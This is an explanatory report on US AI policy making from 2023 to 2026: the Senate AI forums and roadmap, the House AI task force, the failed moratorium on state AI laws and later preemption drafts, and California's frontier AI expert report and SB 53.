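| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 5 besides the hosts |
| 6 December | Catastrophic and other long-term risks | 17 | 2 besides the hosts |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 besides the hosts |

Schumer later said more than 70 senators attended at least one forum. Most seem to have come to see the famous executives. Miller recorded 15 senators besides the hosts at the last five forums, and only one, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, was a Republican. The list may be incomplete, and aides also attended (about 60 at the innovation forum). Even so, few of the Republicans whose votes a bill would need heard the detailed discussions. Maggie Hassan, who later requested GAO's covert test of chatbots, attended the national security forum.

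More than 150 experts took part in the forums. Of the 108 at the first six, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. The balance varied widely between forums. Five of the 15 participants in the workforce forum represented unions. Most of the 21 participants in the national security forum came from technology and defence companies, and the others included two civil-liberties groups and one union. Five people are listed for two forums each, and four of them worked in defence or on national security: Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the aerospace industry's trade association, and Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project.

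The format let participants answer one another, which witnesses seldom get to do at a hearing. At the elections forum, Adobe promoted labels that identify AI-made images. Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League pointed to press reports that Adobe had sold AI-made pictures of the war in Gaza. Adobe had labelled the pictures when it sold them, but she said this did not prevent the harm once people spread them online. At the forum on high-impact uses, the head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI described how his software had helped find child predators, and a labour leader replied that similar tools had been used to watch workers and identify protesters.

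That forum left little time for such exchanges. Its 16 participants shared two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, a researcher on racial equity, said she had no chance to respond when bank representatives dwelt on the benefits of AI in lending.

The organisers published participants' written statements, so the forums left a better record than most closed briefings. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, used his statement to warn Congress about "snake oil" products and suggest minimum performance standards for AI used in consequential decisions. But there was no public transcript, so the replies are known only from participants' own accounts, the senators' remarks and the short summaries in the roadmap.

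### The forum on catastrophic risk

The forum on long-term risks dealt most directly with frontier models. It included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had signed a public call in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Jared Kaplan came from Anthropic, Aleksander Mądry from OpenAI and Martin Casado from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm. The participants also included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the loss of human control over AI.

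Schumer began by giving each participant 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be disastrous for humanity, and a matching "p(hope)". AGI usually means a system as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits, but he told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered because anything in that range was unacceptable. Russell rejected the question because he thought the outcome depended on what people decide to do.

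Several participants answered zero. Russell said they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, but this is one participant's impression, and no one published the answers. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), Schumer told reporters that some people he had expected to be worried were less alarmed than he thought.

The second hour was for solutions. Some participants argued that action on present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, would also help prevent larger ones. Russell complained that many people said there was no risk, while nobody said they knew how to control such a system.

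The senators reported in the roadmap that participants "varied substantially" in their concern but agreed on the need for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk. In line with this agreement, the senators recommended that committees support research into reducing the risks and standard ways of testing models, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The senators favoured rules based on what a model can do, with substitute measures where the tests are not good enough. They had also heard proposals to base rules on the amount of computation used in training.

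The roadmap was much less definite about whether the government should require developers to have a model evaluated before release. The senators asked committees to develop "an analytical framework that specifies what circumstances would warrant" such a requirement. They also asked the committees to define AGI and work out how likely it was and how large its risks would be. Schumer had asked the participants a similar question five months earlier, but a committee chair could not tell from the published summary even roughly how many of the 17 had been alarmed.

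### The roadmap of May 2024

The senators published the 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its most specific recommendation was to raise spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with emergency appropriations to close the gap until then. Schumer said defence would probably need about the same amount again.

Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) traces the $32 billion figure to the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission wanted spending to rise from $8 billion in fiscal 2024 to $16 billion the next year and $32 billion from 2026. According to the roadmap, everyone at the innovation forum agreed that the government should spend at least that much. The participants, who included several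 investors and company heads, were therefore supporting an existing figure, not making a new estimate of what the country needed.

The senators also recommended passing the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data, and funding the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department. They supported a comprehensive privacy law and asked committees to look for gaps in how existing consumer and civil-rights laws apply to AI. Other recommendations covered sexual images made with AI, worker retraining and a possible ban on social scoring. On national security, they asked committees to decide when export controls should apply to powerful AI systems and when a system would be dangerous enough to classify, as the government does with nuclear-weapons information. They did not propose licences or a new regulator.

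Most of the recommendations encouraged committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" something. Rounds had explained why in December, when he told Axios that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them. He said committees would be less willing to take up the ideas if the four senators claimed ownership. This was reasonable, since a Senate chair can ignore a colleague's bill. But the approach meant that after a year of study the group had not settled the wording of any rule for frontier models.

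### Objections, and what the organisers said

Senators from both parties criticised the closed format. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, skipped the opening forum, calling it a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and said the executives should testify in public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but objected that senators asked no questions and that the press was shut out. Schumer answered that Congress needed experts on such a technical subject, and compared the process to the work behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, according to *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023).

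He explained why he invited experts, but not why they had to speak in private. Privacy may have made some people more candid. The opening forum benefited little from this, because executives gave prepared three-minute statements and then talked to reporters outside. The smaller forums are more likely to have benefited.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the combined wealth of the people in the opening forum at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who took part, thought the organisers had tried hard to balance the conversation. Schumer defended the forums similarly in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, saying that civil-rights, labour and creative leaders had sat beside the executives and debated with them.

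The numbers partly support him, at least after the first forum. The complaint in 2024 was that the senators had listened to these people and then left what they said out of the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from more than 20 people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University had described the mood of the innovation forum as positive. He now felt "disappointment and sadness", because participants had repeatedly asked for research on AI's social effects and the roadmap directed funding to narrow technical work and defence. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Janet Haven, who had taken part in the forum on catastrophic risk, called it a "warmed-over white paper".

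Some reactions were more favorable. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who had also attended the risk forum, welcomed the emphasis on investment and thought Congress was avoiding Europe's mistakes. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center liked much of the roadmap but objected to the sections on export controls and classified models, which he saw as a response to exaggerated fears. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, said that educating senators was valuable in itself.

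AI Now's directors were the harshest critics, saying the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" while the chance to legislate slipped away. Schumer replied that committees did not have to wait for one another or for "one massive bill", and that he expected the Senate to pass some bills by the end of 2024, according to Punchbowl News' *White House, Democratic leaders pressure members on Israel bill*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, had told Axios after the opening forum that it was speeding up her committee's work (*CEOs tell senators*, 2023).

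Committees could still act during the process, and three held AI hearings in the week of the opening forum. But Schumer had promised legislation within months, and the roadmap appeared ten months later, less than six months before an election. The Washington Times (2024) reported that when Young was asked that month whether Congress would pass a big AI bill, he answered "Not in the really near term". An earlier start would have given committees more time but would not have settled the disagreement over licensing.

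### What became law

Congress has enacted very little of the roadmap, and nothing that sets general rules for frontier models.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence | Congress passed no emergency bill. The spending law of March 2025 kept most agencies near their previous budgets. |
| CREATE AI Act and Future of AI Innovation Act | The Commerce Committee approved both in July 2024. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. |
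| Protection against AI deception in elections | The Rules Committee approved three bills in May 2024. A Republican objection blocked two of them on the floor in July, and all three lapsed. |
| Comprehensive privacy law | A House committee cancelled its vote on the leading bill in June 2024, and the bill lapsed. |
| Action on intimate images shared without consent | The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. |
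| A decision on export controls for powerful AI systems | The Biden administration issued controls in January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew them in May. |
| A decision on when to require evaluation before release | Congress has not required it, and federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. |
| Work on the meaning and risks of AGI | The defence act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. |

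The executive branch moved faster than Congress, but its measures were easier to undo. Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the forums on work and high-impact uses, and Trump later revoked it. Export controls that would have covered the weights of the most advanced unpublished models lasted four months, but the AI Safety Institute survived under a new name.

The Take It Down Act is the law that most clearly matches the roadmap. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, a month after the roadmap, so the forums could have influenced it. But the roadmap gave the subject only one sentence, and the bill would probably have passed without the forums because it had a narrow purpose,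 sponsors in both parties, victims willing to speak publicly and, later, the first lady's support.

Most of the other ideas were older than the forums. Heinrich had already introduced the CREATE AI Act. In May 2023 Klobuchar had proposed disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI, and the day before the first forum she, Hawley and two other senators introduced their ban on deceptive election material, as Communications Daily (2023) reported. In October the four hosts introduced a bill that included rewards for people who find flaws in the military's AI. That provision became law in December 2023 as part of the annual defence act, but the Senate had put it in its version of the act in July, before the first forum.

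The forums may have influenced senators in ways that legislation does not show. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, expected the opening forum to be a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Young was surprised by how little the participants disagreed about the role of government. Two Republicans put their names to a document that called for large public spending and took catastrophic risk seriously, which they might not have done without months of joint work. But their agreement did not commit their colleagues. Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Schumer lost control of the floor schedule before any of the recommendations on frontier models came to a vote. In September 2026 he requested another classified briefing for all senators, the same format as in July 2023.

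## The House task force of 2024 and the fight over state AI laws

Four senators ran the Senate's study of AI on their own initiative, but the House's party leaders set one up together. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, each appointed twelve members to a task force. That December it published a report that every member supported. Five months later the House voted to bar states from enforcing their laws regulating AI, a ten-year ban that the task force had not recommended.

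### Who served, and how they worked

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired the task force. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led earlier efforts to regulate the industry, was co-chair. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that the members represented the committees with jurisdiction over AI and would seek to produce principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. They would not write legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*.

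Several task force members had some technical or scientific training. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024) lists Bill Foster, a physicist, three doctors, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat in his seventies who was taking university courses part-time towards a master's degree.

Because the task force was not a committee, it could not subpoena a company's test results or hold a markup. Its members consulted more than 100 experts, mostly in private, so readers of its report cannot see how well the experts' claims stood up to questioning. Lieu said the report also drew on research and the members' own analysis. The members consulted the committees that would have to turn their ideas into bills, which should have made the report easier to use.

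### What the task force advised

The report has 15 chapters, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). Its subjects range from farming to national security. The task force adopted the recommendations unanimously, and DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) describes the report as a consensus document.

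The members wanted to regulate AI sector by sector. Agencies that already oversee medicines, banks or cars would apply their own laws to AI in those fields, and Congress would fill particular gaps. The members also advised Congress to proceed in steps rather than attempt one large statute, because the technology was changing quickly and, Lieu said, they did not know what they were missing.

This approach works best when the harm occurs in a field that an agency already regulates. A bank examiner, for example, can ask how a lender's software decides which applicants to reject. The approach suits frontier models less well, because no sector's regulator supervises a company that sells the same model to hospitals, banks and programmers. Sector regulators are also not responsible for finding out, before release, whether the model could help someone break into a computer network.

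None of the 15 chapters was specifically about frontier models. The closest one compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The members found little evidence at the time for restricting open models and advised Congress to keep monitoring the risks. Elsewhere they supported research on testing AI systems and common standards for those tests. They did not propose licences, compulsory testing before release or a duty to report accidents.

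The task force was just as cautious about preemption, neither endorsing a general halt to state laws nor ruling one out. It said federal preemption had benefits and drawbacks, and recommended that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already affected AI in different sectors. If Congress did override state laws, the task force advised it to be precise about definitions and scope. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) summarises the advice in much the same way.

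### What Congress did with the recommendations

At the launch Obernolte said the report would "only be effective if future Congresses implement some of the recommendations", according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. Congress has implemented few of them. The closest match is the Take It Down Act, the 2025 law on intimate images. Obernolte had called intimate deepfakes an urgent problem, and the House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. But the Senate had passed an earlier version two weeks before the task force published its report, so at most the report added House votes to a bill that would probably have passed easily without them.

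Like the senators' roadmap, the report backed the CREATE AI Act on shared computing for researchers. Beyer was one of the bill's lead sponsors, according to Augusta Free Press' *House task force on AI releases first report of recommendations*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, 17 days after the report came out, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it. The members also recommended a national system for verifying identity online, which Foster promoted as a defence against deepfakes and fraud, but Congress has not created one.

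The task force ended with that Congress too. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, had hoped that House leaders would extend it or turn it into a select subcommittee, because so much work remained. They did neither, so follow-up fell to committees with other priorities.

### A ten-year halt inside a budget bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Six committee members had served on the task force, and four of them, including Obernolte, were Republicans.

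At an April hearing, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had already asked the committee for "one federal standard" and said companies could not afford 50 different ones. Obernolte agreed, and said Congress had a "limited amount of legislative runway" before the states got too far ahead, according to Insurance Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025). In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz had suggested copying the moratorium on internet taxes that Congress first passed in 1998, as Tech Policy Press reported in *US House Committee Advances 10 Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*.

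These were general arguments, and no witness had testified on the clause itself. The committee published the text on 11 May and began its markup on the afternoon of 13 May. According to S&P Global, Republicans defeated several Democratic amendments, including one by Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, that would have removed the moratorium.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule requires every part of such a bill to have a real effect on the budget. Obernolte therefore argued at the markup that the moratorium would safeguard $500 million for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems with AI, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). Because the committee had to present the moratorium as protection for this funding, it had little reason to examine what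 state AI laws did.

### A hearing after the vote

A subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, a week after the full committee had approved the clause. It opened at 10:20 a.m., according to the transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026). Pallone was in the Rules Committee arguing against the bill, so a colleague read his statement at the hearing. House leaders finished the text of the whole bill at 10:40 that evening, and the House passed it the next morning.

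Of the four witnesses, only Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute opposed the moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute supported it, while Marc Bhargava of the investment firm General Catalyst preferred a national framework to a patchwork of state policies. Bhargava mentioned that his firm had invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce spoke mainly about Europe, and the chairman's first question was about European fines on American companies.

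No witness represented a state, although the clause was about state laws. State officials had to make their case in writing, and the subcommittee added letters from the National Association of Attorneys General and the National Conference of State Legislatures to the record.

Pallone cited the task force's report to argue against the clause. He wrote that Republicans had "touted" the report, but that it offered broad concepts rather than finished legislation and had recommended studying preemption. He also objected that the committee had ignored the advice on scope, because the moratorium covered any AI or "automated decision-making system". Kak described two such systems that were unrelated to the race to build better chatbots. One had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and the other had falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud.

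The sponsors made some changes before the floor vote. The final House version applied to state laws regulating AI that had "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It still covered a very wide range of software and did not replace the state laws it suspended with a federal rule.

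### The member who had not known

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her could have defeated the bill. On 5 June she presided over a hearing on AI, where she called the section "a pause for 10 years in federalism", according to MeriTalk.

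*After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (The New York Times, 2025) names only Greene as having missed the AI clause. At about the same time, Mike Flood of Nebraska admitted missing a different clause, which limited judges' power to punish people for contempt. Greene blamed the length of the bill, which was more than 1,000 pages long and kept changing until shortly before the vote. Members had eight hours overnight to read the final version.

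Democrats had little sympathy. Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania said he had raised the AI provision during the debate, and Lieu advised reading bills before voting on them. The clause had been public for eleven days and was about 450 words long, by PolitiFact's count. Greene needed an aide or a colleague to tell her it was there, not an expert on frontier models to explain it, but her party's leaders wanted her vote on taxes and had no incentive to tell her.

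Johnson defended the moratorium as vital for national security and indicated he would not remove it for Greene, as Caldwell reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). Greene objected that it overrode states' rights, and a fuller briefing on competition with China might not have changed her mind.

### The Senate removes it

Cruz rewrote the clause in June to fit the Senate's budget rules. His version tied the ten-year halt to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Some Republicans opposed it because they now feared for popular internet grants as well as state laws they valued, Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

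White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the moratorium, and it was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports. Senators would have heard from officials from their own states, many of them members of their own party.

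Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws that protected privacy and children online. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some of these laws, but she then abandoned the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, offered an amendment to delete the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced that he would not seek re-election, cast the only vote to keep it, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

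The 99-1 margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was certain to lose. The vote also did not show that senators wanted to leave AI to the states for good. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the result would also allow work on a new federal framework.

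### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the defence bill. Congress passes one every year, so members try to attach measures that could not pass alone. Trump publicly urged Congress to put a single federal standard in the bill or pass it separately. But a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which gave Democrats more power over it than they had over the budget bill. Some Republicans also remained opposed, and the leaders gave up in early December. Trump signed the defence act later that month without the provision.

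On 11 December he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which pursued the same aim with powers he already had. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers.

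A president cannot override state laws with an executive order alone. The federal government can argue in court that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or places too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. The first argument is weak for frontier models because Congress has passed no general statute governing them. In the order, the president acknowledged the need for legislation by directing Sacks and Kratsios to prepare a recommendation for Congress.

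### The White House's recommendations of 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a policy framework, only a few pages long, that asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI. The proposal would have barred states from regulating the development of models, which the White House considered inherently a matter of interstate commerce. It would also have barred them from penalising a developer because someone else had used its model to break the law.

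The White House plan would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection. It would also have let them decide where companies could build data centres and how state agencies used AI. These exceptions addressed some of the complaints that had defeated the moratorium. But the plan went further than the ten-year moratorium in having no expiry date.

The White House advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new regulator, which resembled the task force's sector-by-sector approach. It also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models. It did not ask Congress to make developers test their models before release or report accidents, so the states would have lost their power to regulate development while developers faced no equivalent federal duty.

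Obernolte took a different course in June, when he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft that would override state laws on the development of models for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the draft's formal title as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan had called the 2025 moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", although she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers.

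The draft would replace the state laws with federal duties. Large frontier developers would have to write plans for dealing with risks before they released new models, follow those plans and report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The draft would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

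The draft would still let states regulate what happened "upon or after the deployment" of a model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a state rule on what a chatbot may tell a child concerns the model's use, but a company might have to retrain the model to comply. Critics of the draft argued that states were a first line of defence against the dangers chatbots pose to children. The main bills of late 2026 avoided much of this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

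### The case for one national rule, and the replies

The most common argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many state laws. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, told the May 2025 hearing that legislators across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, with different definitions and requirements. Obernolte and Bhargava said startups would suffer most, since a large company can afford lawyers for every state.

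But most bills never become law, so their number is a poor measure of the burden. Reason, which sympathised with the moratorium, put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. Kak said about half of the proposed state laws dealt with deepfakes, and many others required companies to tell people when they were using AI. Few startups would have to redesign a product to comply with those. She added that small businesses also buy AI and need protection from sellers who make false claims. The cost argument is stronger for laws that regulate how developers build models, but a state can exempt small companies from those, as California did in its 2025 frontier developer statute.

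Thierer argued that a moratorium would not leave people unprotected. Laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and consumer protection already apply to AI, as the attorney general of Massachusetts had pointed out, and states could still pass rules that treated all technologies alike. Kak replied that people would have to rely on slow, expensive lawsuits after they had been harmed, and that some harms cannot be put right. Her objection is especially strong for frontier models, because a lawsuit would come too late if a model helped someone carry out a serious attack, whereas rules about testing or safety plans are meant to work before release.

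Supporters also argued from precedent. Thierer and Cruz cited the internet tax moratorium of 1998, and Bhargava cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Neither closely matches the 2025 clause, which would have suspended state safety rules without supplying federal ones. The moratorium stopped states from imposing certain taxes but left them free to regulate harmful conduct online. The 1996 act set federal rules for an industry that federal and state agencies already supervised.

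Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the hearing, feared that heavy regulation would let China take the lead in AI. Bhargava estimated that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones. But the witnesses offered little evidence that state laws had slowed American developers, and Heather testified that private AI investment in the United States was 12 times China's in 2024. The witnesses warned mainly about laws that states might pass later.

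### The case for state experiment, and the replies

Kak argued that states could act quickly and target particular problems. Many states had passed laws on deepfakes before Congress passed the Take It Down Act. Pallone wanted Congress to learn from the states' work when it wrote a federal law. If several states try different rules, Congress can see which ones companies follow and which cause needless trouble, rather than relying on experts' predictions at briefings.

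Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed a broad AI law in 2024, came to regret how complicated it was and asked Congress to override it. Thierer took this as evidence for a moratorium. But one would also expect this when states experiment with laws, since Polis learned that the law had problems and called on his legislature to fix them while other states watched.

The argument for letting states experiment is weaker when one state's rule affects everyone. A developer usually sells the same frontier model across the country, so it may adopt the strictest state's requirements everywhere. Thierer called this the "Sacramento effect", after California's capital. Voters in Ohio have no say in what California's legislature decides. State rules on how a hospital or landlord uses AI don't raise the same problem, and this is the best reason to treat the development of models differently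 from their use. But it is a reason for Congress to write a national rule, and until it does, a strict state's law may be the only binding one that protects people in Ohio.

Obernolte and Trahan disagreed in 2025 about how preemption would affect Congress. Obernolte wanted Congress to act before the states had gone too far with their own laws, because a national law becomes harder to agree on once each state has its own rules to defend. Trahan thought a moratorium on state laws would remove the pressure on Congress to act. Companies that dislike differing state laws have a reason to support a federal statute. If Congress gave them preemption first, they would have less reason to accept duties in exchange.

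Later events fit her view better. With the state laws still in force, Obernolte's 2026 draft offered companies a shorter and narrower override of state law than the moratorium had. It would also have required the largest developers to plan for risks and report incidents. Models had become much more capable by then, which may explain part of the change.

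## California's expert report and the law that followed

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a bill on frontier models, on 29 September 2024 and asked three academic leaders for advice the same month. After the resulting expert report, he signed Senate Bill 53, also on frontier models, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. The Senate forums and the House task force also ended in published advice, but neither led to a law on frontier models.

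### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over a state bill.

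In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He said any rule had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

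But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also rejected the argument that California should not regulate risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. These concessions mattered later because they publicly committed him to some kind of law.

His complaint about high-risk settings has the same weakness as the House task force's sector-by-sector approach, because a frontier model can be dangerous before any customer uses it.

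### Who wrote the report

Newsom chose the three leaders: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They recruited scholars from their own institutions. The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), lists 23 authors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie.

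This selection is open to question because Li had argued publicly against SB 1047 before the veto and was running an AI start-up. Newsom was therefore taking advice from someone who already shared his view of the bill. The authors said they acted independently of their institutions, but that does not address the leaders' own opinions. The outside review addresses this concern better, because the 24 experts who reviewed the draft included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both publicly supported SB 1047. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who took part in the Senate's first forum, was among the authors.

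Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on how to carry out the law. One of that report's advisers has gone to OpenAI, and one of its writers has gone to the state office that receives incident reports. Both finished their work on the report before they moved, and Cuéllar's new job is weak evidence of what he thought in 2025. Still, a government that wants advice from people with no prospect of working for a developer will have few people to choose from.

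### The evidence and the comments

The group, which ran no experiments on models, based its account of the science on an international report led by Bengio and written by 96 experts, and on the developers' own safety documents. OpenAI, for instance, had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The group also used an index that rated 14 major developers on openness. Their average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for the effects of their products.

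Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that tobacco and oil companies had known more than the public or legislators about the harm their products did, and had kept much of that knowledge to themselves. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they concluded that a government should be able to check what an industry tells it. They used the example of seat belts to argue that a safety rule need not make a product less useful.

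A government that acts early may impose useless rules, but if it waits for proof it may act too late. This was the report's main problem, and Congress faces it too. The report proposed rules that would produce evidence for later legislators, such as compulsory disclosure and incident reports, and called this approach "trust but verify". Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and much of what he got came from the companies, which supports the case for such rules.

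The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and accepted comments through an online form until 8 April. It received more than 60, and universities, companies and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. Some respondents thought the tobacco comparison unfair because AI companies already published safety reports voluntarily. Others doubted that the state had the technical skill to regulate AI. Respondents disagreed about using computation as a threshold, though everyone who raised it acknowledged that it had serious flaws.

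The final report has a section on these objections and the changes made in response. It adds newer evidence of risk, discusses the constitutional limits on forcing companies to disclose information, and warns more strongly against relying on computation alone. The individual comments were not published, so readers cannot tell which company asked for what. Even so, this is a fuller account of how outside advice changed a text than the Senate forums produced.

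### What the legislature did with the advice

The report does not argue for or against any bill. Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature. Three weeks after the final report, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments based on the report's advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new version as an attempt to implement the report with a "light-touch approach". The table compares the report with the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

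| Subject | The report's advice | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks, safeguards, security and testing before release | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Mostly adopted |
| Training data and effects on society | Disclose where data comes from and how people use the model | No such duty | Left out, though an earlier state law covers training data |
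| Outside testing | Build up independent assessment and give researchers legal protection | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Weakened |
| Incidents | Require reports from developers, accept them from users, start with a narrow definition and widen it as evidence comes in | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the public may report too | Adopted, but no agency can widen the definition |
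| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Special protection for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, including for warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct | Partly adopted |
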